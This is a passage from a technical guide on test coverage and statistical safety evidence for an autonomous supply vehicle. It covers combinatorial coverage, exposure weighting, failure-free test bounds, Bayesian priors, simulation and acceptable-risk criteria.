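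| Combinations to cover | Number possible | Covered by one trip | Fewest trips that cover them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 135 | 15 | 12 |
| Triples | 540 | 20 | 33 |
| Sets of four | 1,215 | 15 | between 99 and 111 |
| Sets of five | 1,458 | 6 | 243 |
| All six factors | 729 | 1 | 729 |

For sets of four, Colbourn and colleagues knew of a plan with 111 trips and a proof that at least 99 were needed. Such uncertainty is normal. According to NIST, the US standards institute, mathematicians generally don't know the size of the smallest array.

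The 12 trips that cover every pair can cover at most 240 triples, or 44% of them, so a report of "100% combinatorial coverage" is incomplete without the value of *t*. With 1,000 trips, the testers could also run the 33-trip plan 30 times and cover every triple at least 30 times. The repetition would be valuable for a system that may slide off the track on one muddy trip but not on the next.

The calculation should use the log of conditions that occurred rather than the test plan, because testers can't control the weather and a trip that starts in daylight may end at dusk. The log also helps when a trip fails. If one pair of conditions caused the failure, there are 15 possible pairs, and testers can rule out any that also appeared in a successful trip. This is only safe if the pair causes a failure every time it occurs. If it causes a failure one time in ten, a successful trip doesn't rule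 it out.

Combinations of levels don't capture the order of events. Kuhn lists a tool that generates sequence covering arrays, which cover orderings of events the way covering arrays cover combinations of levels. Two sequences, one the reverse of the other, are enough to test every pair of events in both orders. Testing every order of any three events takes more than two sequences.

Researchers also use "coverage" to mean other things. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) distinguishes between scenario coverage (how scenes develop over time), situation coverage (the circumstances inside and outside the vehicle) and requirements coverage. Tests could expose a vehicle to every pair of conditions without ever checking the requirement to give way to pedestrians.

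### How many factors does a failure take?

The right value of *t* depends on how many conditions must occur together for the system to fail. If every failure needs at most two, testing all pairs will trigger every failure, provided that each one occurs reliably when its conditions are present. The Department of Defense calls this kind of testing "pseudo-exhaustive" because it could find as many failures as testing every combination, with far fewer tests.

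The main evidence comes from NIST's studies of software failures, including the medical-device recalls, in which one or two factors caused 96% of the faults. Kuhn also compares browsers, servers, database systems and network security software. The share of failures caused by a single factor varied widely between them and tended to be lower for software with more testing or more users, probably because people had already found the easy faults. No failure in any of these collections involved more than six factors.

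The supply vehicle's table has only six factors, so the six-factor upper limit doesn't reduce the number of trips. The pattern below that limit is more helpful. If the vehicle's software resembled the medical devices, 12 well-chosen trips would cover nearly all the combinations that trigger faults, and 33 would cover still more. But all of this evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault usually appears only when the inputs meet a condition that a programmer wrote, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300". It may not apply to the vehicle's neural networks.

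Kuhn also mentions road accidents that needed several conditions at once. In one, the rain, the car's shifting angle and the direction of the sun caused its sensors to miss street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians. In another, the brakes didn't engage for a white trailer against a bright sky, partly because of the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road. Kuhn counts three factors in the first case and four in the second, so a test of all pairs could have missed both. Two accidents are too few to show how often learned systems fail in this way, and Kuhn offers no count for learned systems comparable to the one for conventional software.

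### Comparing test data with training data and the real environment

For learned systems, researchers have also tried using combinations to compare two data sets. Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of combinations in one set that are missing from the other. If a system was trained on the second set, the missing combinations are those in the first set that were not in its training data.

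Kuhn gives an example in which models had to decide whether satellite images contained an aeroplane. The researchers had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, and described each image by 12 features with three ranges each. A model trained on the southern set did worse on the northern images, but a model trained on the northern set did not do worse on the southern ones, which seems surprising because it had fewer images to learn from.

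The combinations in each image set may explain this. Of the pairs in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern set, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern set. The northern training set, though smaller, therefore covered more of the pairs in the other region's images. This is a single comparison, and the two regions may differ in ways the 12 features don't describe. Kuhn says much more work is needed to understand how such differences relate to accuracy.

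Other results are mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a study in which a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) cites evidence that the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the dataset. For now, missing combinations are worth testing, but their absence is a poor basis for predicting the test results.

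The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to define adequacy criteria for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and gives two example metrics. One measures the diversity of the test data, meaning how much they differ from the training data. The other measures sufficiency by comparing the interactions between features in a dataset with those in the real operating environment. The manual gives no formula or pass mark for either, but set difference coverage is one way to calculate both.

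Suppose the supply vehicle's camera system learned from pictures that contain 108 of the 135 pairs of conditions. The test pictures contain 120 pairs, 18 of which are missing from the training pictures, so the difference is 18/120, or 15%. If the difference were zero, the test would show only how the system handles familiar pairs, and a good result might not extend to new ones. But a higher difference isn't always better, because a test made up entirely of unfamiliar conditions would reveal little about how the system performs on an ordinary day.

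For the second metric, the testers need to know which pairs occur on the network. If a year of logs from human-driven lorries contains 90 pairs and the test data include 81 of them, 10% of the pairs from real use are missing. Testing these missing pairs is more urgent than testing a pair that has never occurred on the network. A weakness of this comparison is that it gives equal weight to a pair that occurs every day and one that occurs once a year.

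### Coverage by count and coverage by exposure

Exposure-weighted coverage corrects this by adding up the exposures of the tested combinations instead of counting the combinations. The table gives invented exposures for the supply vehicle's nine combinations of light and surface, as percentages of all trips.

| | Paved | Gravel | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 45 | 20 | 5 |
| Dusk | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Night | 9 | 7 | 4 |

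One team tests by day on paved roads and gravel, and by night on paved roads. It has covered three of the nine combinations of lighting and surface, or 33%, but they account for 74% of real trips. A second team skips daytime driving on paved roads and gravel, assuming it is easy, and tests everything else. It has covered seven combinations, or 78%, but they account for only 35% of real trips. The first team has better coverage when measured by trips, and the second when measured by combinations. The first team has no evidence about mud, and the second has none about the conditions of most real trips.

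Many published scores ignore exposure. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods for generating test scenarios on six equally weighted dimensions. Variety in regional traffic rules therefore counts as much as the presence of pedestrians and cyclists, even for a vehicle that never leaves one road network.

Weights can also disguise a gap. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for driving simulation, combines coverage of single categories with coverage of pairs:

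coverage = α × (weighted average of single-category coverage) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The weight α is between 0 and 1. If the tests include every level of every factor but only 60% of the pairs, the score is 80% with an α of 0.5 and 96% with an α of 0.9. Readers therefore need the separate coverage figures for levels and pairs to interpret the score.

Exposure matters even more when testers report how well the system performed. In an example from Wiesbrock, a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a tester with the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached this figure by weighting their results by the real proportions.

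The same method lets testers reuse old results when the vehicle's use changes. If a new outpost doubles the number of muddy trips, they can recalculate the overall failure rate without driving again. But they need some results for every combination of conditions that matters. If nobody drove on mud at night, they can't work out the failure rate for those trips by changing the weights.

Wiesbrock objects to combinatorial tests because the combinations don't occur equally often in use, so the share of tests passed isn't a valid estimate of reliability. That is a good reason not to use the results as a failure rate, but testers can still use combinatorial tests to look for weak regions. If a combination occurs on one trip in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 trips has about a 10% chance of including it, while testers can design a covering array to include it.

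An average over real use can also hide a weak region. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is close to the limit of one in 100 million, so the system appears acceptable even though its failure rate for one group is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the system must meet the requirement for each group separately.

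Testers can combine the two approaches. The method in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts with a covering array over the influential factors, then adds random tests with probabilities proportional to the square root of exposure. If one condition has 64% of the exposure and another has 4%, sampling in proportion to exposure would give the first 16 times as many extra tests. Using square roots gives it only 4 times as many. Rare conditions therefore get more attention, and testers weight the results of the random sample to match real use so that the overall estimate isn't distorted. Exposure doesn't include severity, however, and a rare combination may be the one in which a failure would kill someone. Testers have to account for severity when they set the level of testing by risk.

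### The factor nobody listed

A factor that nobody listed can't lower any of these scores. Suppose the supply vehicle's testers have covered all 135 pairs, for a score of 100%, but made every trip in clear air. If they add dust as a seventh factor with three levels, there are 189 pairs, and the same trips cover 153 of them, or 81%.

Dust was hard to think of as a factor, but including it would not have required more trips. According to Colbourn and colleagues, 12 trips can cover every pair of levels for seven three-level factors, the same number as for six.

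A fatal crash shows the danger of such an omission. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, outside a marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the automated system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. It also found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

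The investigators gave the probable cause of the crash as the inattention of the safety operator, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. They didn't attribute the crash to a misleading coverage score, but a test list with the same omission as the design would not have revealed the problem. If the list contained only pedestrians on the pavement and at crossings, testers could combine both cases with every kind of light and weather and report full coverage.

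The supply vehicle's table has a similar flaw. One of its levels is "vehicles and people on foot", which doesn't specify where the people are. The testers could fully cover that level using only people standing beside the track, and never learn what the vehicle does when someone steps out from behind a parked lorry.

Testers have several ways to look for missing factors. The simplest is to ask people who know the work. The lorry drivers who already serve the outposts will probably soon mention dust, livestock and low sun. Wiesbrock recommends sampling random cases from the model and showing them to future users as simple animations, since people may notice a missing factor more easily in a scene than in a diagram. However, experts tend to think of conditions that have caused trouble for human drivers, and they may miss one that causes errors only in a machine, such as a reflection in a puddle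 that the camera system misidentifies as an obstacle.

Field data can reveal factors the experts forgot. The Department of Defense tells its testers to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment and to promptly detect data drift, a change that makes the system's inputs no longer resemble earlier ones. Trips without failures also help if someone checks whether the declared factors can describe everything in the log. However, the vehicle may have to encounter a condition before anyone adds it to the list. A human-driven lorry with the same sensors could collect much of this data at lower risk, although other road users might respond differently to a lorry with a driver.

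Testers can also search for missing factors by repeating trips under conditions that count as identical. If the vehicle succeeds on 15 trips and fails on 5, and all 5 failures came shortly after a convoy had passed, the convoys probably changed something that the table leaves out, such as the amount of dust in the air. Under Wiesbrock's rule for levels, a failure rate that varies within a class means that the class is too broad. Another method is fuzz testing, in which software feeds the system random and unexpected inputs. It can produce conditions that nobody would have thought to list, but many of them may never occur on a real road.

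None of these methods can prove that the list of factors is complete. If testers keep finding new factors, they have probably not found them all. Statisticians can use the rate of new discoveries to estimate how much remains unseen.

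## How much a finite test can show

Testers can cover every pair of conditions without learning how often the vehicle fails. To estimate a failure rate, they have to count dangerous failures over trips that resemble real use. If they count none, the rate may still be well above zero, because even an unsafe vehicle sometimes completes its test trips without a dangerous failure by chance. They can, however, calculate the highest failure rate at which seeing no failures over those trips would still be plausible.

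### A test without failures

Suppose the supply vehicle has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure on every trip, and the outcome of one trip doesn't affect the next. It completes one trip safely with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trips in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest plausible failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

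(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

Even if all 1,000 trips in the live test budget are failure-free, the upper limit on the failure rate is 2.99 per 1,000 trips. The target is at most 1 per 1,000, so the budget is too small to show that the system meets it. Showing that would take 2,995 failure-free trips.

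The 95% is a property of the method. If the true rate is above the limit, the test will be clean less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this vehicle's rate is below the limit, since that chance also depends on what else the engineers know about the vehicle.

The number of clean trips required depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, notes that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the supply vehicle would need only 693 clean trips, well within its budget. But a vehicle with twice the permitted failure rate would complete 1,000 clean trips about 14% of the time, so a clean test would be weak protection against a bad vehicle.

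### What one failure does

If the testers observe dangerous failures, they can use a longer version of the same formula, which adds the probabilities of seeing that many failures or fewer.

| Dangerous failures observed | 95% upper limit after 1,000 trips | Trips needed to support the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7 per 1,000 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3 per 1,000 | about 6,290 |
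| 3 | 7.7 per 1,000 | about 7,750 |

One failure in 1,000 trips matches the target rate, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly five times as high. Good vehicles can also fail the test. A vehicle that fails on one trip in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trips.

Testers who see a failure on trip 2,000 might extend the test to 4,740 trips and use the second row of the table. If they would have stopped at 2,995 trips without a failure, extending the test gives the vehicle a second chance to pass. A vehicle that averages exactly one failure per 1,000 trips would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testers can avoid this by deciding before the first trip how many failures they will allow and when they will stop.

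They also have to decide what to do if engineers fix the fault, since the repair may have introduced a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. They see no way to gain confidence that a fix introduced no new fault except to run the system for a long time without one appearing. The cautious choice is to restart the count at zero.

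### Independent and representative trips

The formula assumes independent trips. If the testers make ten trips in one snowstorm, all ten may depend on whether the camera can see through that kind of snow. In the extreme case, where each day's trips all succeed or all fail together, 1,000 trips at ten a day provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trips. The upper limit then rises from 3 to about 30 failures per 1,000.

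The 3/*n* limit also assumes that the test trips resemble real use. If the testers favour rare combinations and then weight the results by exposure, 3/*n* no longer applies, and the limit depends on how they divide the trips among the conditions.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software failures are random because the environment feeds the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs, even though the same program either handles a given input correctly or doesn't. A failure rate therefore belongs to a system in a particular environment. If the supply vehicle moves to a new network, the rate measured on the old one no longer applies.

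### Requirements that are too strict to test

One failure per 1,000 trips is a lenient target. In civil aviation, the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even a system with that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft may have many such systems.

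Butler and Finelli, of NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Because of cost, testers rarely have more than ten copies of such systems. A test that ended at the first failure would also give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

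Engineers had hoped to avoid such waits with reliability growth models. They test a program, fix each fault as it appears, and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the repaired version will be. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models useful for modest reliability targets, but report steeply diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. Common faults show up early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and contribute less to the failure rate.

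Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to data from an earlier experiment with six programs. For one program, the model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and that the last one would take about 340,000 years to find.

Faster testing helps if the system makes decisions infrequently, because testers can skip the idle time between them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, with each input testable in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so there is little idle time to skip. An autonomous vehicle that continually reads its sensors has the same problem. Testers also need time to check whether each output was right.

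Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this. To estimate that death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths observed, and safer cars have fewer deaths per mile.

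Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would be enough for a similar claim about the injury rate. The infeasibility result therefore applies to rare failures and doesn't imply that road tests are useless.

### What driverless mileage now supports

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. According to Kalra and Paddock, this was too little driving to compare their injury or death rates with those of human drivers.

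Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reported 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, with far fewer injury crashes than its benchmarks for human drivers. At the national rates for 2013, human drivers would have had about 98 reported injuries and 1.4 deaths over that distance. The mileage was enough for a conclusion about injuries, since a large reduction from 98 should be clearly visible. It was not enough on its own for a conclusion about deaths, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 25% chance of no deaths.

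The national rate is also only a rough benchmark, because it includes driving on motorways, on country roads and in bad weather, where the taxis may not run. Waymo tries to allow for this in its comparison, but readers have to trust its choice of benchmark.

A large commercial fleet can drive 275 million miles much faster than RAND's hundred test cars. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. It also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same, whereas companies update their software and expand into new cities.

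In a discussion of the RAND report on an engineers' mailing list, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for one hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a regulator can look back over billions of miles and see that a car was safe enough, but RAND asked how anyone could know before allowing mass use. Strigini compares this to certifying a new airliner. Most large airliners have had low accident rates, but the authority has to decide whether the new one will too before any passengers have flown in it. Similarly, five years of deliveries might confirm that the supply vehicle met its target, but only after the outposts had accepted the risk.

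### What engineers knew before the test

The calculations so far use only the vehicle's test results. In practice, its engineers have also analysed the brakes, tested the components and perhaps built similar vehicles. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results. The engineers first state how probable they consider different failure rates, and these probabilities form the prior. They then raise the probability of rates that made the test result likely and lower the probability of the others.

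Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior knowledge. If a system has run without failure for a time *t*₀, the probability that it survives a further time *t* is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free trips, such an observer would give the supply vehicle a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 without failure. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the same chance to a billion more.

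Strong prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, Littlewood and Strigini require an even chance that the system will survive a million hours, but allow only a thousand hours of testing. The observer must then believe before the test that the chance is already almost even.

A good record with similar products is one possible basis for such a belief. But someone who knows only that a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten should put its chance of success next time at 11 in 12. The remaining 8% chance of failure is high for a claim about extreme safety. This estimate also assumes that the next product is like the last ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

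#### A prior that assumes the worst

Few engineers can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to specify only part of this prior distribution. For example, the supply vehicle's engineers might say they are 50% confident that it fails on at most one trip in 10,000. The analyst then fills in the rest of the prior in whatever way gives the least favourable conclusion about whether the vehicle meets its target.

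If the vehicle is good, the worst case is that it fails on one trip in 10,000, because any better vehicle would be more likely to produce a clean test. If it isn't, the worst case is a failure rate just above the target of one in 1,000, because a much worse vehicle would probably have failed during the test. The good vehicle would complete 1,000 clean trips 90% of the time, and the bad one 37% of the time. The engineers started with equal confidence in both, so their confidence that the vehicle meets the target is now 90/(90 + 37), or 71%.

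| Confidence before the test | Confidence after 1,000 clean trips | Clean trips needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | about 5,710 |
| 50% | 71% | about 3,270 |
| 90% | 96% | about 830 |

The vehicle would pass within its budget if prior confidence were 90%, but at 50% it would need more trips than the simple calculation required. This is because the analyst has assumed the worst about everything the engineers left out.

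The method protects against a badly chosen shape for the prior, but not against overconfidence. If the engineers say 90% because an earlier vehicle did well on paved roads, when their evidence justifies only 50%, they will report 96% confidence instead of 71%. The 1,000 clean trips won't expose the mistake, since a vehicle just above the limit would complete that many more than a third of the time. The assurance case should therefore give evidence for the prior and show the result for a more pessimistic one. Strigini says that later work has looked at changes to a car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on confidence before operation.

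### Estimating what nobody has seen

A low failure rate over past trips gives little reassurance about a situation that never arose on them. Testers can estimate how often the vehicle will meet new situations with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is:

probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

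Suppose analysts read the logs of 2,000 trips by the human-driven lorries and label each trip with its most unusual situation, such as "flooded ford" or "sheep on the track". If 14 situations appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next trip brings a situation not in the logs is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. That is about 7 of the next 1,000 trips.

This works because each trip in the logs can be checked against the other 1,999 as if it were new. Its situation will be missing from the others only if it occurred just once. This is true of 14 of the 2,000 trips, so 0.7% of the trips would have contained a situation new to an analyst who had seen all the others.

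The count could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance, which would give an estimate of 0.5% or 0.9%. The estimate also depends on the labels, because analysts who split "sheep on the track" by the number of sheep will find more situations that occurred only once. It doesn't include anything missing from the logs.

A new situation isn't necessarily dangerous, but if the vehicle failed dangerously in one of every seven new situations, those failures alone would use up its allowance of 1 failure per 1,000 trips.

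#### Why the estimate can be slow to fall

How quickly further trips reduce the 0.7% depends on how often each rare situation occurs. If there were 52 of them, each occurring on one trip in 1,000, the share of trips with an unseen situation would be about 0.7% after 2,000 trips and below 0.002% after 8,000, when the logs would almost certainly contain all 52.

The distribution may instead have a heavy tail, with many situations that are each extremely rare but together fairly common. For example, the second most common unusual situation might occur a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on. Analysts would then need about four times as many trips to halve the unseen share. It would fall from 0.7% to 0.35% after 8,000 trips, and to 0.07% after about 200,000.

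Conventional software can have such a tail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of them would barely change the failure rate. The data are about faults in programs rather than situations on roads, so they don't establish how long the tail is for the supply vehicle, but they do give testers a reason not to assume it is short.

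### Deciding when to stop

Testers often stop when further tests no longer reveal anything new. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine specialists in automated driving at nine companies in six countries. Two described a "data saturation" criterion, under which a system can progress once it has driven far enough and still behaves as expected. One of them described mileage targets for each stage of a release. None of the nine reported an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios was comprehensive or realistic enough, and some said time and resources also influenced the amount of testing.

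*WM-Cov* proposes a more explicit rule for simulators that generate new traffic scenes in response to the vehicle's own driving. Testers look at a window of recent runs and stop when they meet all of these conditions:

- Coverage has grown by less than a chosen amount.
- The number of new kinds of valid failure is below a chosen limit.
- The uncertainty range for the failure probability is narrow enough.
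- The share of artefacts, meaning apparent failures caused by the simulator, is low.
- No required condition is still missing.

Only valid, non-duplicate runs count towards coverage. If testers request a pedestrian on a rainy night and the simulator produces daytime traffic with no pedestrian, the run doesn't cover the requested case.

The researchers tried a version of the rule based on coverage, new failures and artefacts, using a pool of runs they had built to include duplicates and artefacts. The rule stopped after 66 runs, none of them artefacts. A method that selected runs for coverage alone reached higher coverage but took 109 runs, some of them artefacts. A method that selected the riskiest runs stopped early with narrow coverage.

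Sixty-six runs are few for a claim about rare failures. Even if they had been independent, representative and free of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4.4%. But WM-Cov deliberately favours risky runs, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the rate on the road. The rule helps testers avoid wasting runs on repetition, but the researchers say their results don't set a universal number of runs or establish that a system is safe enough.

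The labels are also unreliable. In an audit of 141 cases, exact agreement was only 41%, mainly because of disputes about which failures were duplicates. If testing ends when new failures stop appearing, testers who call more failures duplicates will stop sooner.

#### When a flat curve misleads

Testers may plot the number of situations discovered against the number of trips and stop when the curve flattens. But if the last 200 trips revealed nothing new, new situations could still occur on up to 1.5% of trips, based on the rule of three with 95% confidence.

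The risk is greater if testers keep checking and stop at the first quiet stretch. If every trip on a network has a 1% chance of revealing something new, however long testing continues, a particular block of 200 trips has a 13% chance of revealing nothing new. But testers who watch for any run of 200 such quiet trips have about an 82% chance of finding one within their first 1,000 trips. They would then conclude that discoveries had stopped, even though the rate hadn't changed.

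The curve can also flatten because the testers keep driving in the same conditions. Dry summer trips will eventually stop producing new situations, even though snow would produce more. A simulator may also run out of new scenes long before real roads do. Before they stop, testers can change the route, season or scenario generator and see whether discoveries resume. They should also check whether the run of trips without a new situation is long enough to rule out the rate that concerns them. To support a claim that new situations arise on fewer than one trip in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trips without one, in a block chosen in advance.

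### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious way to get more trips. The supply vehicle could drive a million simulated trips without risk to anyone, many of them in snow or with people stepping onto the track. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook puts the number of possible conditions and scenarios for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions, and recommends using simulation to supplement live testing, not replace it.

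A million clean simulated trips would give an upper limit of 3 failures per million in the simulator. To apply this to the real vehicle, testers also need to know how often the simulator misses a real failure:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of real failures that the simulator misses

Suppose the testers recreate all 1,000 live trips in the simulator, and both the real and the simulated vehicle complete every one safely. The testers have found no missed failures in 1,000 comparisons, so the upper limit on the second term is about 3 per 1,000. Adding the first term hardly changes the total, so the million simulated trips have not improved on the figure from the live trips alone.

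Testers can do better by comparing measurements from each live trip, such as the braking distance and the distance at which the vehicle first detected a person, as well as success and failure. If these measurements match the simulator's across many conditions, and the engineers can explain why from the physics, they have a reason to trust the simulator in conditions they didn't drive. This is easier for brakes than for cameras. The specialists interviewed by Song and colleagues considered perception especially hard to simulate because of shadows, reflections and other effects of light. They also thought a simulator could be good enough to test planning or control but not perception.

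Apparent failures need checking too. *WM-Cov* classified 690 (57%) of the 1,219 simulated events in one set as artefacts. In a separate trial with two driving systems, only 304 of the 360 requested runs were complete. In one group of 15 requests, the driving system never responded, so a tester who just counted runs without a collision might have recorded 15 successes.

A simulator is more dependable for finding failures than for proving there are none. If the simulated vehicle drives into a ditch when the satellite signal drops out in snow, testers can try to reproduce the failure with the real vehicle on a closed track. If they succeed, the finding is useful no matter how inaccurate the simulator is elsewhere.

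The simulator should also run the same software as the vehicle, as the Department of Defense recommends where practical. One of the specialists told Song and colleagues that a model can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit a vehicle's computer. If that happens, simulated trips with the uncompressed model would not show exactly how the vehicle behaves.

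## Setting the acceptable risk and scoping the test by it

If the supply vehicle completes all 1,000 live trips safely, its testers can claim only that it has fewer than about 3 dangerous failures per 1,000 trips, but the target is 1. Whether to pay for more trips or use the vehicle anyway depends on how much risk someone would accept and what they would get in return. Testers who settle this first can plan a test that helps with the decision. In its software guidelines, DOT&E (2003), the Pentagon's office for operational testing, likewise puts assessing the risk before defining how much testing would give enough assurance that the risk will fall to an acceptable level. Testing lowers the risk indirectly, by showing whether engineers need to change the vehicle or planners need to restrict its use.

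For the supply vehicle, the head of logistics might write: "I would accept 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 trips, because we have too few drivers to keep the outposts in fuel through the winter." This statement records who accepts the risk, how much they accept and for what benefit. If the vehicle only saved wages, the same person might reasonably accept much less risk. There is also a question of fairness, since the outposts get the fuel while people who walk along the track bear some of the risk.

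### Criteria for acceptable risk

Aviation authorities favour an absolute target, a maximum failure rate that applies whatever the alternatives are. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also suggests one, of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation. Testers can easily convert such a target into an amount of testing. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the EU figure would take about 30 million hours without a death. But once a system meets its target, the target gives its makers no reason to improve it, even if a cheap sensor would prevent half of the remaining failures.

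British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer has to add a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The UK's Health and Safety Executive also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. To apply ALARP, testers have to find out how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Counting dangerous failures with and without an extra sensor would take far too many trips, so testers would probably compare something they can measure on every trip, such as the distance at which the vehicle detects a person.

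French transport law requires new automated transport systems to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. This rule is attractive because people already live with the existing risk, but testers need to know the existing systems' failure rate under the same conditions. Suppose the logs of 2,000 trips by human-driven lorries contain two dangerous events. That suggests a rate of 1 per 1,000 trips, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 3.1 per 1,000. An automated vehicle with one dangerous event per 1,000 trips could therefore be anywhere from three times as safe as the lorries to five times as dangerous.

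In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered automated vehicles justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent" human drivers as its benchmark, a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired. Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes more testing than showing that it is no worse. If the lorries' rate were exactly 1 per 1,000, testers would need 2,995 clean trips to show that the vehicle is no worse and 5,990 to show that it is at least twice as safe.

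A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. For example, a vehicle could prevent ten deaths among drivers but kill two pedestrians who would otherwise have been safe. Testers should therefore report the risk to each group as well as the total. Planners can also combine the criteria. For the supply vehicle, they could set an upper limit of 1 failure per 1,000 trips, apply ALARP below it, and separately compare the risk the vehicle poses to pedestrians with the risk the lorries pose to them.

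### The severity and probability matrix

The US military ranks each hazard by how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is, using a method from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists Revision E with Change 1 as the current edition, and AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, dates that edition to 27 September 2023. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited Revision E in May 2026. According to a 2024 briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare a Revision F if they recommended it.

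In Revision E, a catastrophic outcome includes death or permanent total disability. A critical one includes permanent partial disability, or injuries that put at least three people in hospital. A less severe injury is marginal if it makes someone miss at least one working day, and negligible otherwise. The percentages in the table are the standard's examples of the chance that the outcome occurs during one item's life.

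| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

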